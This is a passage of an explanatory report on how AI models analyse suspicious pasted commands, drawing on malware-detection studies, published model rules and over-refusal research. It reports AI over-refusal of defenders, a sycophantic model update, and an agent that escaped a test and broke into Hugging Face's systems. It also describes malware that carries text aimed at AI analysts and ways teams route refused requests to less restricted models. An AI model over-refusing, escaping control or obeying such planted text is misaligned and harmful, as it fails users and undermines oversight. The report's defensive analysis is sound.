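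*AutoMalDesc* (Apostu, Preda and colleagues, 2026) tested both verdicts and written summaries. Most of the team work at the security company CrowdStrike. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model, on 900 scripts with summaries based partly on what each script did in a sandbox. They then had it label a much larger collection, kept the labels that seemed reliable, and used them to train a second version.

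The test set had 3,636 scripts in five languages, half of them malicious. Before training, the model classified 83.1% of them correctly as malicious or benign, and the second version reached 91.5%. Much of the gain came from Windows batch files, where accuracy rose from 52.7%, barely better than guessing, to 82.4%. The original model classified 94.2% of PowerShell scripts correctly, and training added about one point. An assistant can therefore be good with one kind of command and poor with another that looks similar to most users.

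People also compared the two trained versions' summaries of short scripts. They found most summaries accurate but counted 27 hallucinations, or one for every 9 to 16 summaries. The rate is a range because the paper's figures imply two different totals for the summaries judged. The second version was easier to read, but it sometimes exaggerated the danger of harmless scripts and called some scripts "formidable threats". Several judges preferred the plainer first version for harmless scripts.

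The training also led the model to describe scripts it had only read using phrases from the sandbox reports, such as "Modifies proxy settings". Apostu and colleagues count this as successful transfer of knowledge, but a user could easily take such a phrase as a report of something that happened in a test. An assistant should therefore make clear whether it has only read the command or has seen it run.

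### Judging whether a script is malicious

Wang, Topolovec and colleagues report the clearest error rates in *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*. They gave five open models 200 benign and 196 malicious PowerShell scripts and asked whether each was malicious.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed attack rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 91.7% | 10.5% | 3.0% |
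| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 91.2% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Mixtral | 90.2% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.6% | 12.7% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 84.1% | 2.6% | 28.1% |

The accuracy and error-rate columns are slightly inconsistent if every model judged all 396 scripts. The discrepancy disappears if the error rates exclude between 2 and 9 scripts per model and the accuracy figure counts those scripts as wrong, presumably because the models gave no usable verdict on them.

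Gemma missed the fewest attacks but flagged more than a quarter of the benign scripts. If 10 of every 1,000 pasted commands were malicious, about 3% of warnings would be correct at Gemma's error rates, compared with more than a third at Mixtral's. If 300 of every 1,000 were malicious, Gemma's low miss rate would be a much greater advantage.

These rates may not apply to commands pasted into a chat. The scripts were long, averaging about 15,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers also removed all comments so that the models couldn't rely on them. A one-line command is quicker to read but gives a model much less context. The scripts came from public collections on GitHub, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results.

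Wang and colleagues also asked each model to mark the malicious code in a script. They deleted what it marked and sent the remainder to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 security products. On average, 40.3% of the products had flagged the original scripts. Deleting the marked code lowered that share by 23 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. But detections fell to zero for at most 26.2% of the scripts, a result reached with GPT-OSS-20B, which marked 29.4% of the lines. Llama 3.3 marked half as much, and detections fell to zero for 13.1% of the scripts.

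VirusTotal is an imperfect test of whether the harmful code is gone. Deleting lines can stop a security product from recognising a file even if the harmful part remains, and a product may keep flagging leftover code that can no longer do anything. Wang and colleagues don't report results for deleting the same amount of code at random, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the models' choices. Still, at least one product flagged what was left in about three-quarters of the scripts or more. An assistant may be right that a command is malicious without having found everything malicious in it, so it shouldn't advise a user to delete the suspicious part and run the rest.

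The team also compared the models' explanations with VirusTotal's descriptions, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. All five models scored between 82% and 85%. These scores are a weak guide to accuracy, because two very similar explanations can still differ in an important detail, such as whether a script reads a password or sends it somewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't fully capture factual correctness and plan to have experts judge the explanations. They did not fully test the models on obfuscated scripts or on scripts containing text meant to manipulate the model, and leave that to later work.

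### What models tend to miss

Models had more trouble with longer scripts in several of these studies. In Kim and colleagues' test, models given longer scripts failed to finish their answers more often and found fewer of the hidden items. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, almost always finished but still found fewer items in longer scripts, so a complete, well-organised answer may still miss parts of the script. Many pasted commands are too short for this to matter, but a short command can download a long script, and a single encoded string can contain one.

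Wang and colleagues found that models did badly on several scripts whose harmful actions came near the end, after a long stretch of ordinary operations. They suggest dividing long scripts into sections and having the model examine each in turn. That may help, but it won't solve the problem by itself. When Kim and colleagues divided scripts that were too long for a model to take in at once, length still reduced accuracy. An assistant that has read only part of a script should tell the user which part.

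Some actions are harmful or harmless depending on who does them and why. All five of Wang and colleagues' models classified the same four malicious scripts as benign. These scripts collected details of user accounts and network settings, changed the dates recorded on files, or took screenshots. Administrators and backup programs do these things too. On average, only 18.1% of security products flagged the four scripts.

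In such cases, as with Homebrew's installer, the answer depends on where the script came from and what the user wanted. The model may already understand exactly what the script does, so an assistant can learn more by asking the user than by analysing the code again.

A command can also run content that isn't in its text, such as a file it downloads. Kim and colleagues excluded from their answer key anything that depended on another computer or on what happened when the script ran, so even a perfect score wouldn't cover a downloaded file. The scripts Patsakis and colleagues studied contained an average of 6.6 addresses each. A script tried its addresses in turn until one supplied a large enough file, then ran that file. GPT-4 could recover most of the addresses, but an address doesn't show what the file does.

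Running a script under observation can reveal some of what reading it misses. The research tool PowerPeeler does this to recover hidden PowerShell code. If a command downloads a file, an assistant that has only the text can name the address, but it has to tell the user that it doesn't know what the file will do.

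## What do AI developers' published rules ask of the assistant?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. These documents don't appear to include an example of a user pasting an unreadable command, so applying them to this case requires some interpretation. OpenAI's rules favour decoding and explaining the command, even if it is malicious, but refusing to improve it. Anthropic's general principles support the same approach, but in some more specific instructions Anthropic told Claude not to explain malicious code at all.

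### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source in a "chain of command." Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from the developer (whoever built the product on top of the model) and then the user. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can set them aside if the context suggests it should. Text from other sources, such as a web page, has no authority.

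OpenAI revises the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026, which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision on October 29 reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Unless another date is given, the rules described here come from the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025. Most of them are probably still the same in substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest text with an earlier one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". But the October 2026 revision changed some defaults and the guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so individual rules may now differ.

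### Decoding and explaining

One root rule prohibits the assistant from giving detailed, actionable steps for harmful or illicit activities. A working malicious command might count, so an assistant following only this rule might hesitate to write out the decoded version.

OpenAI makes an exception for content the user has supplied. The assistant should comply with limited requests to "transform or analyze" it, even if it would refuse to write the same content from scratch. OpenAI's examples include translating, summarising, classifying and encoding. Decoding isn't on the list, but it is encoding in reverse, and explaining a command is a kind of analysis.

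OpenAI makes this exception because the user already has the content, so transforming it adds little risk, and because other software can often do the same job. This reasoning fits Base64 especially well, since a person can run an encoded command without decoding it, and decoding mainly lets them read it first.

Under the exception, the assistant should use only material from the user's own text, without adding harmful detail or guessing at missing parts. It also can't use a link from the user to retrieve disallowed content.

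The limit on links matters for commands that download a script. The assistant can explain the command and name the address, but whether the assistant may fetch the script is less clear. Homebrew's installer isn't disallowed content, and an assistant often can't tell what a script contains until it downloads it. If the user pastes the script's text, the exception covers it. Fetching can also mislead the assistant. The PasteSwitch attackers checked each visitor before choosing what to send, so an assistant could receive a different script from the one the user would get.

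### Explaining a malicious script versus repairing it

The exception also forbids the assistant to "clarify or correct instructions" intended for harmful or illicit activities. A separate root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour applies to improving a user's plans. So the assistant can explain a malicious script but shouldn't make it work better.

Any explanation makes a script clearer, so a strict reading of "clarify" would forbid much of the analysis that the exception allows. It makes more sense to read the rule as a ban on supplying a missing step in the instructions, or resolving a vague one, in a way that helps the attack succeed.

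Refusing to fix a malicious command can protect the person asking. Suppose someone follows a fake installation guide, the command fails, and they paste it into a chat with the error message. The assistant would normally take this as a request for a fix, as in OpenAI's similar example of a user who pastes code and failed tests. But if the command is malicious, fixing it would complete the attack on the user. The assistant should explain what the command was trying to do and not repair it.

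The table applies the rules to six requests about a script that the assistant knows is malicious. The answers are interpretations, since OpenAI doesn't discuss these cases.

| Request | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the Base64 | Yes | The output comes entirely from the user's text |
| Explain each line | Yes | This is analysis of the user's text |
| Give the variables readable names | Probably | The script does the same thing as before, though it becomes easier to adapt |
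| Fix the error that stops it running | No | This corrects harmful instructions |
| Make the Windows script work on a Mac | No | This lets the attack reach more computers |
| Stop antivirus software from detecting it | No | This adds new harmful detail |

Rewriting a Windows script for the Mac can let it attack computers that the original couldn't, while translating a paragraph into German gives it no new abilities. This difference explains the fifth answer, which may look surprising because "translating" is on OpenAI's list of permitted transformations.

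The assistant can draw this distinction only if it recognises that the script is malicious. All five models in Wang and colleagues' study classified the same four malicious scripts as benign, and a model that made this mistake might repair such a script as if it were harmless. If a broken command came from an unfamiliar page, the assistant should therefore find out more about the command's origin before offering a fix.

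### Instructions inside the pasted text

A script can contain text meant for the assistant, such as a claim in a comment that Apple has approved the script. The assistant should treat this text as untrusted, which means analysing it without obeying any instructions in it.

Under one of OpenAI's root rules, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. Ordinary text in a user's message has the user's authority, and few people put quotation marks around a command they paste, so the assistant could mistake the command for the user's own instruction. OpenAI therefore asks the assistant to identify where the pasted material begins and ends, and to treat it as if it were quoted.

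In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, point out the strange request and ask whether the user wants it carried out.

In another example, closer to judging a command, a developer asks the model whether a comment is spam, and the comment includes a note telling language models that it isn't. The correct answer is still that it is spam. By the same reasoning, a code comment vouching for a script shouldn't make the assistant more confident in it. The assistant should probably be more suspicious, since someone writing an ordinary installer has little reason to reassure an AI, and it should tell the user about the comment.

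The same rule covers text that appears only after decoding. If a decoding program returns a sentence telling the assistant to call the command safe, that sentence is tool output and has no authority.

When a user pastes a command and asks what it does, an assistant that can run commands shouldn't treat the question as a request to run it. OpenAI says that when the source of an instruction is unclear, the assistant should ask for confirmation before taking any action that could cause harm.

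### Assuming good intentions

When a request has both innocent and harmful interpretations, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume the innocent one. For example, it should tell a shop owner about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could ask the same question. A question about what a command does is an easier case, because the person asking may well be the one the command would harm. If they say they plan to use the command on someone else's computer, the assistant should refuse to help, even with information it would give to other users.

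OpenAI also says the assistant should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. It can still ask where the user found the command and whether they have already run it, because the answers affect what the user should do next.

The assistant doesn't usually need to wait for those answers. OpenAI prefers it to attempt the task while asking its questions, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. The assistant could decode the command and ask where it came from in the same reply. The user may also have answered already, for example by mentioning a CAPTCHA two messages earlier. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on using earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

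Users may also repeat the attacker's description of the command, as in "This just frees up disk space, right?" OpenAI's rule against sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) applies here. The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question.

### Uncertainty and side effects

OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is consistent with Patsakis and colleagues' advice on scripts that a model can't decode.

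OpenAI's closest example involves MD5 hashes, short codes that a program calculates from text. A model can't easily calculate one without a tool. It may give the hash of "hello" from memory, because that hash appears in many programming tutorials. If a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", it should recommend a dedicated program.

Base64 is easier for models than MD5, so the example doesn't rule out a model decoding a short string itself. But a long string containing an unfamiliar web address is closer to the "gremlin" example than the "hello" one. Under another rule, the assistant should use a tool, hedge or decline to give a confident answer when it isn't sure enough, especially if a mistake could cause real harm.

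The assistant should mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Someone deciding whether to run a command needs to know which parts the assistant couldn't read. OpenAI also prefers ordinary language to percentages unless the user asks for them. So "I can read this command, but I haven't seen the script it downloads" is better than "This is 80% likely to be safe", and the user also learns what is missing. The August 2026 section on capabilities and limits presumably covers statements like this, though OpenAI's release notes give only its title.

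The rules on side effects apply most directly to an assistant that can take actions itself. It should prefer reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises. OpenAI also expects it to treat the user's own computer differently from a disposable sandbox.

Under the honesty rule, the assistant should also explain the possible side effects of what it recommends. If a user asks about Homebrew's one-line installer, "It installs Homebrew" would be correct but incomplete. The assistant should also mention that the installer uses administrator access and may download developer tools.

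### Does the assistant have to warn the user?

Under another root rule, the assistant should take the initiative to prevent "imminent real-world harm" if it notices someone is in danger. The rule seems relevant here because a person about to run an infostealer could have their passwords stolen within moments.

But OpenAI illustrates the rule with physical dangers, including a gas leak, a stranger outside someone's home and unstable scaffolding, so applying it to stolen passwords is an interpretation. The wording gives some support for this, because the duty to prevent harm isn't limited to physical harm, while the duty about dangerous advice in the same sentence is limited that way. However, OpenAI tells the assistant to disclaim expertise and offer generic safety advice in these situations, which would be a poor warning about a command because the user needs to know specifically what is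 wrong.

Even if the rule applies, it doesn't support a strong warning about every opaque command. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant sees through a camera that a user has walked away from a lit stove. It should say nothing until there is smoke, and OpenAI labels an earlier warning "premature". An encoded command with no other sign of danger is a bit like the unattended stove, and a command from a fake CAPTCHA is more like the smoke. The comparison isn't exact, because a user who pastes a command has asked for the assistant's view, unlike the user who left the stove.

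The honesty rule gives a clearer reason to warn the user. Under this rule, deliberately withholding information that would "materially change" the user's understanding is a form of lying. An assistant that recognised an infostealer but told the user only that "it reads some browser files" would break the rule. A related guideline is that the assistant should briefly point out when the user seems to be heading towards something that conflicts with their long-term goals, then respect their decision.

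In an ordinary chat, it makes little difference which of these rules produces the warning. It matters more when a developer has configured the assistant, because the developer can override the honesty rule but not the rule about imminent harm.

### When the attacker configures the assistant

OpenAI says that people who create custom GPTs may play the role of developer, and ChatGPT users can encounter malicious custom GPTs. An attacker's instructions can therefore take priority over the victim's. The table shows which rules a developer can override.

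| What the assistant should do | Level | Can a developer override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour | Root | No |
| Give untrusted text no authority by default | Root | No, but a developer can give some text authority |
| Try to prevent imminent harm | Root | No |
| Avoid lying or misleading by omission | User | Yes, explicitly |
| Avoid sycophancy | User | Yes, explicitly |
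| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Yes, even implicitly |

OpenAI gives an example of a developer overriding the honesty rule. The developer has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know which model it uses. When a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure, and OpenAI counts this as correct behaviour.

Telling users that malware is safe is much worse than hiding the name of a model. The root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour applies to requests from developers as well as users, so the assistant should refuse to call malware safe even if a developer tells it to. But it may not recognise what the developer is doing, because an attacker can describe a malicious command as their own company's installer and the assistant may have no other information about it.

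The Spec is also unclear about whether a custom GPT's creator can override the honesty rule. One of OpenAI's additional commitments for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, is that customisation should never override principles above the guideline level. The honesty rule is above that level, so this commitment seems to protect it inside a custom GPT. But the Spec elsewhere treats the creator as a developer, and developers can override the honesty rule.

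Users can avoid much of this problem by pasting the command into a new, ordinary chat. The custom GPT's creator doesn't control the instructions there, so any text meant to influence the answer would have to be in the command itself, where it has no authority.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on detailed rules than OpenAI's Model Spec. Under both, the assistant should treat instructions in a document or search result as information, be open about its uncertainty, and volunteer information that the user would probably want.

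The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best overall. People who ask what a command does might include potential victims, developers, students and a few attackers. This favours a clear explanation, which could save the potential victims from serious harm but would teach little to an attacker who wrote the command.

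Anthropic sets firmer limits than OpenAI on what the business configuring the assistant can do to users. The business can restrict Claude's help, but it can't turn Claude against users, for example by having it deceive them in ways that damage their interests. An instruction to vouch for a malicious command would clearly break this rule. Claude would still have to recognise that the command was malicious, so the rule doesn't protect users from an attacker who convinces Claude that the command is harmless.

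Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions Claude receives at the start of each conversation in Anthropic's apps. In 2025, the prompts for several Claude 4 models included an instruction not to write or explain malicious code, even if the person seemed to have a good reason for asking. This conflicts with OpenAI's exception for content the user supplies. Taken literally, it would stop Claude from explaining malicious commands, which are the ones users most need to understand.

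Claude could follow such an instruction and still protect the user by saying that the command looks malicious, that the user shouldn't run it, and that Claude can't explain the details. This would be enough for many people who haven't run the command. Someone who has already run it needs more detail, because the right response may depend on what data the command took.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids using its models to create or distribute malware, but allows for exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. The policy governs what users may do, so it doesn't settle how Google's Gemini should answer someone who has found a suspicious command and wants to know what it is.

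These documents leave the assistant's developer to decide how much evidence should trigger a warning about a command, and whether the assistant should show the decoded text of a malicious command or only describe it. Showing the text lets a knowledgeable user check the explanation, but it also gives a ready-to-copy command to someone who may not read the warning. OpenAI's exception permits showing the text but doesn't require doing so when the user has asked only for an explanation.

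### Intended and actual behaviour

All of these rules describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target that usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training may lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned in unexpected ways. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

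A model can depart from its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which contributed to the problem. A similar failure could be dangerous for someone who pastes a command and hopes to hear that it is fine, since the user may give a reassuring answer a thumbs-up before discovering that it was wrong.

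OpenAI has since released a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and says a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by more recent rules. The tests try to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well a model handles pasted commands. Explaining a pasted command also involves several rules at once. For example, a model might follow one rule by resisting instructions hidden in a script, then break another by inventing part of a web address while decoding it.

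Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An opaque command would make a better example, especially in a pair. Both commands could be encoded and download a script, and the user could ask the same question about each, but one would install ordinary software and the other an infostealer. OpenAI would then have to show how the two answers should differ, and what the assistant should say when it can't tell which command it has.

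## Should the assistant ever refuse to decode or explain?

An assistant rarely has a good reason to refuse to explain a single pasted command. Refusing leaves the user with no information about what the command does, and the assistant can explain it without calling it safe. The case for refusing is stronger with a long malware file, but even then it mostly supports leaving out certain details.

### What attackers and victims gain

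The person asking may be an attacker who has found a malicious script and wants to learn from it, or who has written one and wants to test whether an assistant recognises it before they send it to victims.

Explaining a single command gives little help to an attacker who wants to reuse it or to one who is testing it. An attacker can copy and reuse a ClickFix command without understanding it. An attacker who is testing a command also learns something from a refusal, because if the assistant explains ordinary commands, refusing this one shows that it found the command suspicious. The company that runs the assistant is more likely to catch such testing if it looks for accounts that submit many versions of the same command.

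A refusal can harm potential victims far more. They already have the command and can run it without help. Some will take the refusal as a warning and stop. Others may assume that the assistant is overcautious about anything technical, particularly if it has refused harmless questions before, and go back to the web page, which has clear instructions and a reason to follow them. Someone who has already run it can't tell from a refusal whether the command installed a program or stole their passwords.

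A long malware file is a harder case. An attacker who wants to adapt one has to understand how its parts work together, and a good explanation could save them a lot of study. But it would save just as much work for a company trying to find out what an intruder took.

The company and an attacker often need different things. The company needs to know what the malware collects, where it sends the data, what it changes on the computer and how to remove it. An attacker would gain more from a cleaned-up working copy or a lesson in avoiding antivirus software. An assistant can provide the first kind of help and decline the second. OpenAI draws a similar line between analysing harmful material and improving it. The assistant will then decline some legitimate requests, since analysts sometimes have to study how malware avoids detection in order to detect it.

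### Judging a request by its content

The AI security company Irregular has proposed that a refusal should depend on what a request would technically achieve, because attackers can lie about their purpose (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). In one of the paper's examples, two requests ask for the same actions, including copying files that may contain passwords and then deleting the logs. The requests differ only in the purpose stated in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

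Linder and colleagues rate each request on five properties, which they developed with security practitioners. The practitioners labelled sample requests while ignoring any stated purpose. Linder and colleagues then revised the definitions wherever two similar requests seemed to deserve different answers. The table applies the properties to the two cases. The table's ratings are interpretations, since Irregular doesn't discuss pasted commands.

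| Property | Explaining one pasted command | Explaining a long malware file |
|---|---|---|
| How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none | Little, unless the answer includes reusable code |
| How much harm the attack could do | Often stolen passwords or money | Varies, and can be severe |
| How much expertise the answer supplies | Usually little, since free programs decode Base64 | Sometimes a lot |
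| How much the answer helps defence | A lot, if it stops someone running malware | A lot, for someone dealing with an infection |
| How often legitimate users ask | Probably often | Less often, and mostly for work or study |

The first row matters most for a pasted command. Linder and colleagues rate a request to scan code for common weaknesses as a "minimal contribution" to an attack, and the rating rises only when the user also asks for a program that exploits those weaknesses. Explaining a command that already works should rate no higher than the scan.

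The framework lets each company decide how to weigh the properties. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* includes an example of a very strict policy, which allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It doesn't consider how much the answer would contribute to an attack, so it could block explanations of the most dangerous malware, which victims most need to understand. Irregular warns that such a policy would block many useful defensive requests.

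Irregular acknowledges two other limits. Experts currently rate the requests by hand, so a company would need to automate the ratings before an assistant could use them. The framework also treats each request separately, which lets an attacker split a harmful project into small, innocent-looking pieces.

The assistant should stop helping if a user volunteers a malicious purpose, as OpenAI's rules require. If the user doesn't mention one, that proves little, because an attacker can easily leave it out.

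*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents also consider the environment they are working in and, for example, always refuse to help with offensive work on hospital or power grid systems. This could matter for an assistant that can operate a computer, but one that sees only a pasted command has no environment to inspect.

### How often models refused defenders

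Security work often involves attackers' tools and vocabulary, so a model trained to refuse attackers may also refuse the people trying to stop them. Declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in 2,390 conversations, with every request coming from a defender at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

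The team, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI, tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The table shows how the combined rate varied with the request.

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a security-sensitive word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
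| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making systems more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

In a study by Campbell and colleagues, the models refused requests with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as those without. The study describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but it sorted the students' requests using a list of words, so the groups probably differed in other ways. For example, a student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something riskier than one who doesn't.

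A separate test suggests that the models were reacting to more than forbidden words. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of the listed words or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Replacing "payload" with a milder word may therefore not be enough to get an answer.

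When Campbell and colleagues rewrote requests to remove statements of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is surprising, because people expect explaining their role to help. The team suggests that attackers often claim to be security researchers, so models may have learned to refuse requests that include such claims.

These figures rest on few requests. The published rates imply that about 135 of the conversations included a statement of authorisation, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% represents about 11 refusals. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a sensitive word and a statement of authorisation, appears to come from about ten requests. The paper also describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused. If the team retried only those, some might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewriting.

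The way the team counted refusals is an even bigger problem for anyone interested in pasted commands. A program marked an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". An assistant that fully explained a command and then called it potentially malicious would have counted as refusing. Such warnings are most likely in malware analysis, so the 34.3% may be especially inflated.

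Campbell and colleagues checked the program against human judgement on 200 answers. It marked 50% of them as refusals, while people marked 35%. The researchers therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. The true rate for malware analysis is probably lower than a third, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### Newer models and ordinary users

The study's exact rates probably don't apply to the models of late 2026, but over-refusal persists. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused Kim and colleagues' task, which was to find addresses in malicious scripts. In July 2026, refusals disrupted the response to a serious attack.

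An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing large numbers of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers.

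Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because his business depends on open models. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, also used the case to argue against limiting American models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, describing the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to prepare a model of their own before an attack.

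None of this shows how often current assistants refuse to explain one pasted command. Hugging Face submitted attack material in bulk, and the students in the competition often wanted working tools. Campbell and colleagues reproduce one refused request, which was for a program to try default passwords on every web app on a network. Someone who pastes a Base64 string and asks "What does this do?" is asking for much less, and probably won't use words like "payload" or claim to be authorised. Assistants may well refuse such requests less often.

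But the decoded command may still look like an attack to the assistant. If the assistant refuses to explain it, an ordinary user who can't read the command may not know what else to try, whereas a security analyst can rephrase the request, use another tool or read the script.

Describing the problem might make an assistant a little more willing to help. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, writes that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when students described damage that had already happened, though the effect disappeared if the request also contained attack vocabulary. Someone who has already run a command should say so anyway, because it changes the advice they need.

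### The "safety penalty"

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, made a broader criticism in August 2026. It calls the time security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as deobfuscating malware, a "safety penalty". Attackers can avoid the penalty by choosing a less restricted model, so in Talos's view the safeguards slow down defenders more than attackers. Talos says that switching models delayed the response in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

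Talos wants organisations to control the safeguards on their own security tools. It recommends that they measure how often their models refuse, and suggests ways to keep working when one does. They could run their own model, rent computers to run it on, or share one with other companies in their industry. They could also use a commercial model for most tasks and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model without the same restrictions. Some security companies already use several models or host their own because of refusals, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026).

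Talos is writing about security teams, and accepts that the same safeguards make sense in ordinary business use. But someone at home with a suspicious command also needs a defensive analysis, and they have no security team and can't be expected to run an open model.

A company that makes a consumer assistant could adapt Talos's last suggestion. If safeguards stopped its main model from explaining a command, ordinary software could decode any Base64 and a second model could describe the result. The second model would need to be good at reading code, because a wrong explanation could be worse than a clear refusal.

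### Access programmes for verified defenders

Campbell and colleagues found that claiming to be authorised didn't help, and an assistant can't check such a claim from the conversation alone. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore verify people outside the conversation and then relax some safeguards on their accounts.

OpenAI's programme was already growing in April 2026, when the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses security work less often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now called Daybreak, and its first level, Daybreak Blue, covers malware analysis and is open to individuals.

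According to OpenAI, applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also turn on stricter account security and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Even then, OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards at this level.

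Anthropic's equivalent is Defense Access, which also covers malware analysis. It is for security staff, independent researchers and others who do this kind of work. Individuals need a paid plan and government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*, and warns that approved users may still encounter some refusals.

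These programmes could help a malware analyst a lot, but they aren't designed for someone with one suspicious command. That person needs an answer within minutes and may be using a free account. They probably don't own a security key and have no reason to buy one for a single question. If they have already run the command, their computer may be infected with an infostealer, which could steal any photo ID they upload to apply.

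The programmes may still help ordinary users indirectly. If verified analysts have another way to get detailed help with long malware files, a company can restrict that help for everyone else without restricting short explanations. It should then design its safeguards to distinguish the two. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October 2026, safety classifiers (separate programs that check conversations and can block a request or an answer) may interrupt malware analysis for people outside the programme. Explaining a pasted infostealer command is a simple form of malware analysis, so a broad classifier could block it too.

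### Malware that addresses the AI

Attackers have also tried to provoke refusals. In 2026, researchers found several pieces of malware containing text that had no effect when the program ran and was apparently meant for any AI model that analysed it.

*GuardBreaker* (WeLiveSecurity, 2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers had added a comment containing a request that AI models are known to refuse. ESET, which runs the security news site WeLiveSecurity, believes they wanted a model to stop reading before it reached the malicious code. WeLiveSecurity also describes malicious software packages with instructions for the model to ignore the harmful code and report the package as clean. Schneier discussed a similar case in June in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026).

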